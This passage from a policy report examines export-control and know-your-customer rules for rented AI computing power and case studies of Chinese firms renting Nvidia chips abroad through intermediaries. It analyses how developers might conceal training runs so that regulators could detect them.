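
### Whose computing power it is

The new rule's ownership test is based on companies, whereas the 2024 proposal's was based on individuals. A customer counts as a restricted-country company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a restricted country. There is no minimum shareholding. For a Singapore subsidiary wholly owned by a Chinese developer, a provider might have recorded only the subsidiary's director under the 2024 test, but now has to look at the developer.

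An independent firm working under contract is harder to catch. BIS addressed this by requiring a license for computing power provided "to or for" a restricted-country company. BIS explains in the preamble that "for" includes access for a customer from an unrestricted country that is training models for a restricted-country company, taking part in that training, or providing models to it. The law firm Holland & Knight quotes this explanation in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

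If a Chinese developer pays a software company in Jakarta to rent 1,000 H100s and train a model for it, the data center's chips need a license even though the software company is entirely Indonesian. The rule considers the purpose of the work as well as the customer's ownership, which is its most useful idea for finding a hidden developer. The identity checks in the 2024 proposal included nothing comparable.

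"Providing models" could cover much more than front companies. It also seems to cover a European start-up that rents a large cluster and sells a finished model to a retailer in Shanghai. BIS presumably had mainly contractors in mind, but cautious data center operators may now want to know where their customers sell their products.

### What suppliers have to find out

All of this depends on knowledge, in the broad export-control sense that the 2024 proposal also used. BIS has made it difficult for a chip supplier to avoid learning who rents from the data centers it sells to. A note to the new section of the regulations requires the supplier to obtain, and be able to produce, information about the foreign data center's own know-your-customer checks. The information must cover whether persons in restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any of the data center's customers.

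The question about direct or indirect ownership is broader than the license test. If an investor in Beijing holds 10 percent of a Singapore company, the company would presumably have to mention her to answer honestly, even though its headquarters and ultimate parent may still be in Singapore. The law firm Holland & Knight thinks the note stretches the meaning of "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership. Another firm, Jones Day, goes further in *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) and describes the license requirement itself as covering companies that people in restricted countries own or control.

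If the data center cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. National Law Review describes the refusal as a red flag that the supplier must resolve before going ahead. The two accounts are compatible if the supplier can rebut the presumption by resolving the doubt some other way. In either case, withholding information no longer protects the data center or its supplier, a large change from the ordinary rental market.

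Suppliers that ship without a license must also notify the recipient in advance that it must follow BIS's know-your-customer guidance and that it will need BIS's authorization if it later uses the chips to serve restricted-country companies above the threshold.

How well this works will depend on the quality of the answers. A data center in Malaysia may know the reseller it deals with but nothing about the reseller's customers. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), expects suppliers and operators to demand more information about their customers' customers, and warns that existing contracts may not entitle them to it. A supplier also has to take much of the information on trust. The presumption penalizes a data center that doesn't answer, but a front company can still give the data center false information to pass on.

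### Existing rentals

Some data centers were already providing large amounts of computing power to restricted-country companies when BIS published the rule. To continue, their operators must obtain a license within 90 days of the effective date, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Applying by that date is not enough, so whether an operator meets the deadline may depend on how quickly BIS processes its application.

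WilmerHale finds this part hard to interpret. BIS does not say which prohibition such a license would lift, and it does not define "significant" computing power for existing rentals, though it seems to mean the 12,000,000 TPP threshold. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also finds it unclear which existing arrangements get the 90 days. Chips in transit on November 19 had a separate 30-day grace period.

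### The exception for recommender systems

A data center may serve restricted-country companies above the threshold without a license if those companies use the computing power only for commercial recommender systems. These systems rank or suggest products, posts or videos, and BIS says that they "do not pose the same national security threat". The exception does not cover systems that generate new content, and the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS.

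An exporter can use the exception only if someone vouches for what the chips are used for. BIS defines a recommender system as one "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for its purpose, so a customer that also trained a chatbot on the same chips would not qualify. The exporter can ask the data center, which can ask the customer, but the customer controls the software.

BIS also draws a different line from the one a pause requires. The rule covers chips used for "training or running" advanced models, and a restricted-country company above the threshold triggers it in either case. A license application might describe a planned training run, but BIS does not need to establish that one is planned. Recommender systems also need training, and the rule does not limit how much of it an exempt company can do.

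### Five countries and monthly reports

BIS added a simpler control for places where it sees a high risk that chips will reach the wrong people. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, whatever the chips are for. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries. According to Holland & Knight, the United Arab Emirates also has a license requirement, except for transactions involving only preapproved entities.

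BIS also threatened governments that tolerate evasion, saying it may restrict imports from their countries, require licenses for more chip exports to them, or put companies that take part in the evasion on the Entity List, the US blacklist for exports.

Recipients whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports with detailed product information. This is one of the few parts of the rule that give the government regular information about American companies. If an American AI developer shipped 5,000 chips to a new data center in Malaysia during a pause, BIS might learn of the delivery within weeks, but it would not learn what the developer did with the chips. A developer that rented chips already in Malaysia would not appear in the reports.

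### Whether BIS had the authority

Congress gave BIS its powers over exports in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to WilmerHale, BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently assuming that it needed a change in the law to control remote access. BIS then issued the rule without that change. A company challenging the rule in court could cite that history and the old guidance, in which BIS explained why computing capacity was not an export.

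BIS answers that the new control is "a logical extension of existing controls". A restricted-country company already needs a license to receive the chips, so BIS sees no reason to let it use them remotely without one. In a press release, BIS (2026) said it aimed to bring protections on remote access into line with the existing controls on physical shipments.

The argument seems strongest for new shipments, because a chip crossing a border is plainly an export, and asking what the buyer will do with it is a normal part of export control. The argument is weaker for a chip that a foreign company has owned for years. BIS then has to argue that letting a different customer log in transfers the chip, which comes close to regulating the service that BIS used to say was outside its rules.

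BIS announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. It is unusual for an agency to say this about its own regulation, and WilmerHale takes the statement as a sign that agencies were split over whether to issue the rule.

In the preamble, BIS also maintains that the 2023 control on chips "for an entity" in a restricted country always covered data centers whose exclusive or primary remote user was such an entity, not just companies that received the chips. "Primary" means using more than 50 percent of the total computing power. BIS's reading of the 2023 control has annoyed export lawyers. BIS says that companies in violation should report themselves.

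The 2023 control and the new one cover different data centers. If a Chinese company rents all 600 H100s in a small data center, the chips' total of about 9.5 million TPP is below the new threshold, but BIS would say that the 2023 control applies because the company is the exclusive user. If the company rents 1,000 of the 10,000 H100s in a larger data center, it uses only a tenth of the total, but the new control applies because those 1,000 chips have 15.8 million TPP.

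Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier rentals "contestable", and *BIS Buys a New Toaster* ridicules them as a retroactive ban. The lawyers have a good point, since BIS would hardly have needed to explain this three years later if the 2023 rule had clearly covered rentals. The May 2026 guidance, which let data center operators carry on for the time being, must have reassured some of the companies that BIS now invites to report themselves.

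### Suppliers' objections and the government's case

Chip suppliers had already opposed the Diffusion Rule. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025) told BIS in April 2025 that the rule was "poorly calibrated" and based on inaccurate data. It objected to worldwide licensing and country quotas for mainstream products, regardless of how customers used them or how large their clusters were. According to the Carnegie Endowment, industry groups and foreign governments also resisted the Remote Access Security Act because it would create sweeping new powers over a cross-border service.

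The November rule addresses some of these complaints. BIS has formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide license requirement and the quotas. A data center in Germany or Japan can buy chips without a license if it does not serve restricted-country companies above the threshold. The main control now depends on the customer and the size of the cluster, as the SIA seemed to want. But the five-country requirement applies regardless of use or size, which is what the SIA disliked about the old rule.

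Holland & Knight also expects customer checks to place a significant new burden on chip designers, exporters, data centers and cloud providers. A chip maker that sells through a server company to a data center may have to gather information about people three or four contracts away. Morrison Foerster recommends that companies use the comment period to comment on the size of the threshold and how BIS adds up linked sites. It also suggests that operators consider putting restricted-country customers on separate systems, which would make the counting easier but could leave machines idle.

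BIS justifies the rule by arguing that restricted countries could use rented computing power to train and run models for weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. If that is right, controls on physical shipments are much less effective when a company can rent the same chips across a border. Chinese companies' use of rented Nvidia chips gives the argument some support. BIS can also argue that suppliers are well placed to question data centers, which have a strong reason to answer if they want the next generation of chips.

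### American data centers and American developers

The rule does not appear to cover data centers in the United States, because the license requirement applies only to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, not to shipments within the United States. BIS also refers to "overseas data centers" in its summary, and WilmerHale describes the control as applying to shipments "to any foreign country". BIS does write of data centers "wherever located", which on its own could include those in the United States.

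So a Chinese company could apparently rent 5,000 GPUs in Texas without triggering this rule. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, the Remote Access Security Act is aimed partly at that case. The bill would bring some foreign access to computing power in the United States under export controls, according to the same report. The 2024 proposal, which has not been finalized, would require the Texan provider to identify the company.

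The location hardly matters for an American developer that has promised to pause. It could pay a consulting firm in Kuala Lumpur to rent 2,000 H100s from a Malaysian data center and continue its training there. The cluster is well over the threshold, and the consultants would be training a model for somebody else, which is the arrangement BIS set out to expose. But the client is American, and the data center could truthfully tell its chip supplier that no restricted-country company owns the consulting firm or benefits from its work. Nobody would need a license for the rental.

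The rule would make it harder for a Chinese developer to secretly break a promise to pause. Renting chips above the threshold outside China would require a license, and the application would give BIS a record of the customer, the data center and possibly the purpose. But the developer would have a reason to hide from BIS even without the promise, and a front company that deceived the chip supplier would also conceal the broken promise. The rule also would not cover training on chips that the developer owned inside China.

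The new checks might still produce a clue about an American developer by accident. A Malaysian data center that wants to be sure its customer is not working for a Chinese company has good reason to ask who the customer's client is. If it insists on a name, the consultants must either name the developer or lie, but they can avoid naming the developer if the data center accepts a signed statement that their client is not from a restricted country.

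## Proposals that would identify domestic customers as well

A paused American developer that rents through an American company would escape both the 2024 proposal and the November 2026 rule. Researchers and legislators have designed checks that apply to customers of any nationality. Most of these designs cover only very large customers to keep costs down, and a developer that continues training in secret may not need to rent enough computing power to be covered.

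### Egan and Heim's scheme

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that American cloud companies investigate any customer whose computing approaches the scale needed for the most advanced AI models. Egan and Heim wanted the government to notice if the Chinese military was using American chips through the cloud, and also to know which American companies were building potentially dangerous models.

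The provider would keep a running total of the operations each customer used, with warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of a threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without having passed the checks would lose access. Egan and Heim suggested setting the first threshold at the number of operations used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, which were then the leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

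Officials would review the threshold regularly. They might have to lower it as better algorithms let developers do more with less computing power, or they could raise it if society became better at handling the risks.

For customers above the threshold, the provider might have to:

1. Identify the company, with proof of incorporation, its registered office, and the names of its directors, senior managers and board members.
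2. Identify key personnel and all beneficial owners, including their dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and government identification numbers.
3. Verify these details, for example in government registers.
4. Obtain a general description of what the computing power is for and, where relevant, investigate anyone to whom the customer sublets it.
5. Watch for changes, such as a larger contract or a pattern of use that looks like training when the customer had said it would be serving users.
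6. Share information with other providers to catch customers who have split their orders.
7. Report high-risk customers to the government.
8. Keep records of whom it supplied and whom it refused.

The government would define the high-risk profiles and receive reports only on customers who fit them. The warning signs Egan and Heim suggest include being on a US sanctions list or export blacklist, strong ties to a country of concern, unclear funding, and a request for far more computing power than leading models normally need. An American front company working for an American developer might have unclear funding but could otherwise look ordinary.

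Egan and Heim's questions about purpose and funding come close to asking whom a customer is buying for, but the provider never asks that directly. In the earlier example, where a consultant in Ohio rents 2,000 GPUs, the check on beneficial owners would identify only her. But the provider might well ask how a one-person company can spend millions of dollars on chips. She would then have to name the developer or invent another source of the money.

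She would probably never face the question. A cluster of 2,000 H100s running at about a third of peak speed performs roughly 5 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, a quarter of what GPT-4 is thought to have needed.

Egan and Heim thought their scheme was workable for several reasons. It would affect only a few customers, and a company that can pay for a model like GPT-4, whose training cost an estimated $50 million, can also handle some paperwork. Customers already have ownership information on hand for their banks. An order for thousands of GPUs usually involves negotiations with a sales team, so the provider knows about it in advance. The provider can also carry out the scheme without looking at the customer's code or data.

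Egan and Heim also expected most customers to fall either far below the threshold or well above it, because frontier developers use so much more computing power than anyone else. That is plausible for developers with nothing to hide, but one that was hiding would stay just below the threshold. The suggested threshold is also out of date, since a cluster of 100,000 H100s would now pass GPT-4's total training compute in about a week. A regulator who kept the threshold there would have to check many more customers than the handful they had in mind, and one who raised it would miss larger hidden training runs.

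Egan and Heim knew that customers might split their orders among providers. Bank customers did something similar, called structuring, when the law required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000. Cloud companies could catch split orders by comparing customer lists, but American antitrust law may restrict what competitors can share. Egan and Heim wanted official guidance on the antitrust question, and suggested private set intersection, which lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. It works if the same name or payment account appears on both lists, so it might miss a developer that uses a different front company at each provider.

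Egan and Heim proposed to address shell companies partly through a new federal rule, due to take effect in January 2024, requiring companies registered in the US to tell the Treasury who controls them. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, which removed most of the help the rule could have given against shell companies. Egan and Heim's other suggestions have held up better. They thought a government team could investigate and spot-check large customers, since there would be so few, and that rewards might persuade employees to report violations. They also warned against weak enforcement. Banks largely ignored their reporting duties for more than a decade, until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports.

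### Checking what customers run, and stopping them

A provider that has identified its customers could also check what they tell it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud companies protect AI models from theft, keep records, verify what customers are doing, and cut off those who break the rules.

On records, they suggested extending the checks in the 2024 proposal to domestic developers of frontier AI. Biden's executive order had required American developers to report their own large training runs but provided no way to verify the reports. Officials could compare such reports with a cloud company's records.

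Verification would begin with the customer's account of its work. If the law required developers to report training runs above a certain size, and a customer claimed to be training several small models instead, the provider would check that claim against its usage data. Heim and colleagues also suggest that providers monitor large customers who say they are not training. This monitoring is nearly what an outsider would want during a pause, provided that the cloud company can tell training from other work when the customer is trying to disguise the training.

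Heim and colleagues suggest that, to protect privacy, the provider could pass on its data only when it has reasonable grounds to suspect a violation of regulations or standards. A developer that secretly breaks a voluntary promise to pause may not have violated either, so the government would have to make the pause binding, or at least tell cloud companies to treat it as a standard.

Having cloud providers enforce government approval of large runs could do more to stop a front company than any identity check. Heim and colleagues describe a system in which the provider withholds computing power for a large run until it has seen the developer's government approval, and stops the run if it exceeds the approved amount. A front company without approval could not start a run large enough to need it, so the provider would not have to find the paused developer behind the company.

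How many customers these proposals would identify depends on the threshold. Heim and colleagues calculate that a run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's order, would require around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 percent utilization. The chip's rated 16-bit speed gives a figure closer to 38,000, but few customers rent on either scale.

They argue that such a high threshold also discourages developers from splitting a training run across providers. If the threshold is slightly above the largest existing models, and the next generation needs ten times as much computing power, a developer would have to use more than ten providers to stay below it at each one. The argument works for a developer building the next generation from scratch, but one that only continues reinforcement learning on a model it already has could need far less computing power and might stay under the threshold with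 a single provider.

A developer could also start training a model with one cloud company and continue with another, so that each provider would see a total below the threshold. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record the speed of the rented cluster as well as the total computation used. If a cluster is fast enough for a reportable run, the provider has reason to question the customer, even one who leaves early.

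In principle, they would also apply the rules to companies that use their own chips. They acknowledge that such a company would be supervising itself, and see a similar conflict of interest in close partnerships like the one between OpenAI and Microsoft. They suggest more outside scrutiny, whistleblower protection and possibly direct inspections.

Heim and colleagues do not list the customer's client among the things a provider must establish, but they recommend learning from the "enhanced due diligence" that banks carry out on risky customers. This can include commissioning an intelligence report on a company and its owners. A good investigator might find out that a small consultancy has one very large client. Heim and colleagues think such effort may be necessary against a well-resourced customer who is hiding its identity, because customers can fake much of the information that cloud companies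 routinely collect.

They also doubt that the government could introduce all this under existing law. The emergency powers behind the 2024 proposal apply to transactions with foreigners. The Defense Production Act lets the government demand information from American companies to assess the country's industrial base, but this falls short of a permanent system of reporting and verification. Congress would probably have to pass a new law.

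### California's duty on cluster operators

California came close to enacting such a law. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, passed both houses of the state legislature in the last week of August 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill mainly to make developers test and secure their largest models, but it would also have required companies that operate very large computing clusters to check their customers.

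The bill defines a computing cluster as a set of machines that are connected by a data center network of over 100 gigabits per second, can together theoretically perform at least 10²⁰ operations per second, and can be used for training AI. An H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so a cluster would need about 50,000 H100s, or about 22,000 B200s, to qualify. Smaller GPU clouds would mostly have had no duties, so a developer could have rented 10,000 chips from one of them without the bill requiring the provider to ask any questions.

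Operators of even the largest clusters would have had to check only customers using enough computing power to train a "covered model". Until 2027 this meant a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. The smallest cluster that met the definition would perform that many operations in under 12 days at its theoretical top speed.

The bill also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of over $10 million. This lower threshold is relevant to a pause because developers may want to keep improving existing models. The bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting a trained model's weights by exposing it to additional data, a definition that could include reinforcement learning. About 11,500 H100s running at a third of their peak speed would reach the threshold in 90 days.

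ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* lists the customer checks, although the association, which represents security professionals, attributes them to developers and not to cluster operators. The operator would have had to:

- obtain the customer's identifying information and its business purpose
- record the means and source of payment, an email address and a telephone number
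- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model
- keep the IP addresses from which the customer used or administered the cluster
- keep its records for at least seven years

Operators would also have had to be able to shut down any resources a customer was using to train an advanced model, according to a California Assembly committee analysis from June 2024. That would have been useful once someone discovered a hidden training run. The Attorney General could have requested records of the steps an operator had taken, but apparently not the customer records, so the state would not have had a list of who was renting.

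SB 1047 would have required the operator to find out what an American customer wanted the cluster for, including whether it planned to train a very large model. ASIS International's list doesn't include the customer's owners or clients. A front company could truthfully say that its business purpose was training models under contract, and the operator could record this without asking who the client was. A cautious operator would probably ask anyway, since it would be hard to judge a contractor's intentions without knowing what the client had ordered.

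Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, and CalMatters' tracker page, *SB 1047*, lists it as failed. Newsom's veto message objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialized ones might be equally dangerous. That criticism also applies to the cluster duty, and more strongly during a pause, when a developer may be hiding a fairly small training run.

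Other opponents thought the bill would burden the industry. Wiener replied that it only required the largest developers to do the safety testing they had already promised. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, similarly defended it as light regulation that would affect only those who spent at least $100 million on training a model or $10 million on fine-tuning one, or who rented out a very large cluster. The two objections conflict, since a lower threshold would have covered more of the models Newsom was worried about but also placed duties on more companies.

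Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed a second bill by Wiener, SB 53 (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). The new law regulates the developers of frontier models but doesn't include customer checks like those SB 1047 would have required.

### Asking the developer

The federal government considered getting the information from developers. In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* proposed requiring regular reports from American companies that develop advanced models and from those that acquire or possess large computing clusters. The law firm Steptoe explains in *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* that the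 proposal relied on Biden's AI order and the Defense Production Act.

A developer would have had to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Clusters would have been covered if they could perform at least 10²⁰ operations per second, as in SB 1047, and had networks of at least 300 gigabits per second. Companies would have reported every quarter on their plans for the next six months, and BIS would then have sent them further questions, according to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*.

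The six-month plans are the most useful part for checking a pause. A developer that announced a pause but planned a large training run would have had to report the run or mislead a federal agency, which is more serious than breaking a public promise. Officials could also have compared the plans with the announcement before any training began.

A company renting out a large cluster would have had to report the cluster, but the proposal didn't routinely require it to identify its customers or ask whom they were working for. If a front company had carried out the training, it would presumably have had to file the report itself, and BIS would have had to use its follow-up questions to find the client. BIS could have learned more by combining developers' reports with the provider records that Heim and colleagues recommend. If those records had shown a run of 10²⁶ operations that nobody had reported,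 BIS would have had an obvious reason to investigate.

BIS accepted comments until October 11, 2024, but never issued a final rule. In January 2025, Trump revoked the order that had called for the reports.

The European Union's AI Act also puts the duty on developers, who must notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model reaches the Act's compute threshold.

### Customer checks outside the United States

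Since 2022, India's national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, has required data centers, cloud companies and providers of virtual private networks (VPNs) to record each customer's validated name, address and contact details, period of hire, IP addresses, purpose in hiring the service, and "ownership pattern". The companies must keep these records for five years after the customer leaves. The rule applies however few chips a customer rents, and it makes no exception for Indian customers.

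On paper, an Indian cloud company has to ask a local software firm for more information than the 2024 proposal would require an American provider to ask of an American firm. The records India requires don't include the firm's client, though a detailed answer about the firm's purpose might reveal it. CERT-In wrote the directions for cybersecurity investigations, so nobody routinely compares the answers with what AI developers have promised.

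Several large VPN companies removed their servers from India because of the directions. VPN companies sell privacy and can move their servers easily, so their reaction may not be typical, but the American proposals also raised the risk of business moving abroad. Egan and Heim wanted an international body, like the Financial Action Task Force in banking, so that customers couldn't avoid the checks by renting in another country. Heim and colleagues also considered giving countries access to advanced chips only if they adopted the scheme.

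The November 2026 rule is an American step in this direction. Its test of whom the computing power is "for" also comes closer to identifying a customer's client than any of the domestic designs do. A legislator could combine the two approaches by requiring every large customer to name the party it is training a model for, whatever that party's nationality.

### Customer checks in plans for a pause

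In 2025, several authors included cloud providers in plans for verifying a pause or an international limit on training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance: Building the Pause Button* uses customer checks most directly. Providers would verify every user above a compute threshold, document the user's planned AI projects and confirm that the user complied with safety regulations. They would also log the user's activity and refuse large amounts of computing power to anyone they had not verified. Regulators would inspect the customer records, usage logs and system settings.

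The inspections add something important to Egan and Heim's scheme, in which the government learns mainly about high-risk customers. If the safety regulations included a pause, a provider would also have to consider the pause before accepting a customer. But the logs would be tied to the verified user, which could be a front company. Its list of intended projects would help an inspector only if the company had to say whose projects they were.

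*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty under which cloud companies could report how much computing power each developer uses and refuse to serve firms without a license. An authority that received reports from many providers could add up each developer's use and detect training runs split between providers. The total would still be too low if some of the computing power was listed under the names of independent contractors. Licensing would be the stronger safeguard because contractors would need licenses too.

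Other plans start from the chips and would check what they are being used for. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), the company or government under inspection has to show that all its large-scale AI computing is permitted. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) first excludes computers that could not support a large training run, such as an individual's PC, and then seeks to verify that the rest are not being used for one. Its authors would prefer to ban only dangerous development, but think nobody yet understands the dangers well enough to define it.

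Under a general ban on large training runs, an inspector would not need to know who was behind a front company. Training a large model on 20,000 chips would be a violation whether the tenant was a famous developer or a consultant in Ohio. The hard part would be finding all the large clusters, getting access to them and recognizing the training.

The pauses of 2026 were different, because OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their own training while other companies were free to continue. An inspector who found 20,000 rented chips training a model in October 2026 would have learned little from that alone, because almost any developer could have been using them legitimately. To connect the run to a paused developer, the inspector would still have needed the name of the tenant's client, and none of these designs clearly requires the provider to obtain it.

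## Chinese technology companies renting Nvidia chips through intermediaries

US export controls prevent Chinese AI developers from buying Nvidia's best chips, so many have rented them in other countries instead. Another company owned the chips, and sometimes a third company arranged the contract. A developer that wanted to keep training during a pause could copy these arrangements, so it is useful to know who in the chain was aware of the real user's identity and how it became public.

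Most of the rentals were apparently lawful until the November 2026 rule on remote access, so the Chinese companies had little reason to lie to their providers. A developer secretly breaking a promise would be more careful, so the comparison isn't exact.

### Tencent and Datasection

In July 2025 Datasection, a listed cloud company in Tokyo, agreed to buy 5,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips for a data center in Osaka. It announced in *Notice Regarding Receipt of Large-Scale Order* (2025) that it had received a large order through a business partner, NowNaw Japan. On October 3 it entered into a second agreement "indirectly", again through NowNaw Japan (*Notice Regarding Large-Scale Order*, 2025). In December it announced a cluster of 10,000 B300 chips in Sydney, bringing the total to 15,000. Both models belong to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which Nvidia may not sell to China.

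Datasection told investors that its customer was one of the world's largest cloud service providers, but it didn't say which one. In December 2025 the Financial Times named Tencent, the Chinese company that owns the messaging app WeChat. The newspaper put the contracts at more than $1.2 billion, for access to a significant portion of the 15,000 chips, and reported that Tencent dealt with Datasection "via a third party", as quoted in Wccftech's *China Tencent Gains Access to NVIDIA Blackwell AI Chips*. The third party is presumably NowNaw Japan. For the Osaka chips, the chain would then be:

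Giga Computing of Taipei (supplied the servers) → Datasection (owns them) → NowNaw Japan (arranged the contract) → Tencent (uses them)

NowNaw Japan must have known whom it was dealing with, and Datasection probably knew too. In a Japanese press release, *アジア最大級の日本初となる NVIDIA B200 搭載 AIスーパークラスターの構築を発表* (2025), Datasection said it was building the Osaka cluster at the prospective customer's request. It also described the customer's size, which it could hardly have done without knowing the customer's name. Asked about Tencent, Datasection's chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, answered, "I don't say yes; I don't say no", according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China's Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*, which relays a report by Barron's.

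A regulator could therefore probably have identified Tencent by asking Datasection who would use the chips. If the regulator had asked only who signed the contract, Datasection might truthfully have named NowNaw Japan.

Datasection announced that it had a very large customer without naming it, and unnamed people then identified the customer as Tencent. A source for Barron's had learned of the connection through business dealings, according to Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China's Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*. Nvidia's spokesperson replied that the export rules allow approved firms to run such clouds outside the controlled countries "by design". Datasection still withheld the customer's name in *Notice Regarding Progress of Previously Disclosed Matter* (2026), which reported on the Osaka order thirteen months after the company first announced that order.

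A reporter would have had less to start from if the provider had been unlisted, with no shareholders to inform, or if the rental had been too small to affect a listed company's results.

The Datasection clusters are large enough to matter for a pause. A B200 can perform about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second. In 90 days, 15,000 chips of that speed running at a third of their peak would perform about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, more than four times the outside estimate for training GPT-4. Tencent had only part of this capacity, and the reports don't establish how much of it went to training.

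### ByteDance and Alibaba

Two people with direct knowledge told the Financial Times in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were training their latest language models in data centers across Southeast Asia. According to the article, which The Irish Times republished as *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, offshore training has increased since April 2025, when the Trump administration moved to restrict sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia made for China. Alibaba and ByteDance did not respond to the Financial Times, and Nvidia declined to comment.

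The usual chain was short:

a non-Chinese data center operator (owns the chips) → the Chinese company (leases and uses them)

The operators knew their customers, and at least some also knew what the chips were for. One operator in Singapore told the newspaper that coming there was an obvious choice because "you need the best chips to train the most cutting-edge models". He could say so freely because the business was legal. An operator that helped a developer break a pause might know as much but would be less likely to tell a journalist.

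DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, was an exception because it trained its models in China, on Nvidia chips it had collected before the export bans took effect. Chinese rules on private data also keep some work in China, because a company that adapts a model to a Chinese client's data can't send that data abroad.

A ByteDance rental in Norway is much better documented. Nscale, a British GPU cloud, filed a prospectus for its New York share listing on September 18, 2026. It warned investors that it depended on a few customers but did not name the largest. *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* (Dina, 2026) describes a loan agreement, filed as a supporting document, that mentions a cloud services contract with a Singapore company, Spring (SG) Pte. Ltd. The $105 million loan financed 2,304 B200s at Nscale's data center in Glomfjord.

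Neither document mentions ByteDance. The Financial Times identified Spring as a ByteDance subsidiary and reported that it had brought in nearly three quarters of Nscale's 2025 sales, which totaled $33 million. The chain here is:

Nscale (owns the chips, with borrowed money) → Spring in Singapore (signed the contract) → ByteDance in China (Spring's parent and, by the newspaper's account, the user)

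Nscale obviously knew about Spring, and so did its lenders, who had reason to care about Spring because its payments would help repay the loan. Public information doesn't show whether Nscale or the lenders had recorded the name ByteDance. A company that gets most of its income from one customer would normally want to know who owns that customer.

ByteDance's arrangement would be easier to expose than Tencent's. Spring is a ByteDance subsidiary, so a provider that asks Spring to name its ultimate parent should get ByteDance's name. The chips total about 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the threshold in the November 2026 rule.

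Lenders' files could help an investigator find rentals that customer records miss. If a provider borrows to buy chips for a particular customer, the lender may have a copy of the rental contract. These files would not help with chips that a provider bought years ago and has already paid for.

### INF Tech in Indonesia

INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health care, reportedly used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia. The Wall Street Journal published the story in November 2025. PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* gives the chain of sales, and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* names the start-up. Both retell the Journal's investigation, so they don't confirm it independently. The reported chain is:

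Nvidia → Aivres, a server maker in Silicon Valley → Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company (owns the chips) → INF Tech (uses them)

Indosat paid Aivres about $100 million for 32 racks of servers. According to The Wall Street Journal's sources, it bought them only after securing INF Tech in Shanghai as a customer, so Indosat knew who would use the chips before it bought them. Tom's Hardware reported that the chips were in Jakarta and that INF Tech rented access to them, although PC Gamer reported in its headline that they went to China.

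Most companies that spend $100 million on chips already have an idea of who will pay for them, so a supplier that asks about the intended user before shipping may get a useful answer. The November 2026 rule relies on such questions. A developer could avoid them by renting chips that were already installed and whose previous user had left.

Tom's Hardware describes the rental as legal and notes that INF Tech was not on the Entity List. Critics worried that blacklisted companies could rent chips the same way. As far as the two accounts show, reporters revealed the arrangement by tracing the servers, and no provider's customer check helped reveal it.

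### Brokers who might not know the buyer

A year earlier, some Chinese developers had rented chips much more anonymously. In August 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that brokers were helping Chinese engineers use Nvidia chips abroad, some of them using cryptocurrency techniques to hide their identities (summarized in Quartz's *Nvidia chips are banned in China*). The Israeli newspaper Globes describes in detail, in Hebrew, the business of one broker, a former bitcoin miner named Derek Aw.

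Aw persuaded investors in Dubai and the United States to pay for servers containing H100 chips. In June 2024 his company moved more than 300 of the servers to a data center in Brisbane, Australia, and three weeks later a company in Beijing was using them. A standard H100 server holds eight chips, so the cluster probably had about 2,400 chips.

The platforms Aw and others used connected buyers and sellers through a "smart contract", an agreement recorded on a public blockchain. Each party appeared only as a string of letters and numbers, and the buyer paid in cryptocurrency. Aw acknowledged that even he might not know who the buyer really was. He and others in the trade added that Chinese AI companies often bought through subsidiaries in Singapore or elsewhere as a further disguise. The chain could look like this:

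investors (paid for the servers) → the broker's company (runs them) → an anonymous account on the platform → a Singapore subsidiary → the Chinese developer

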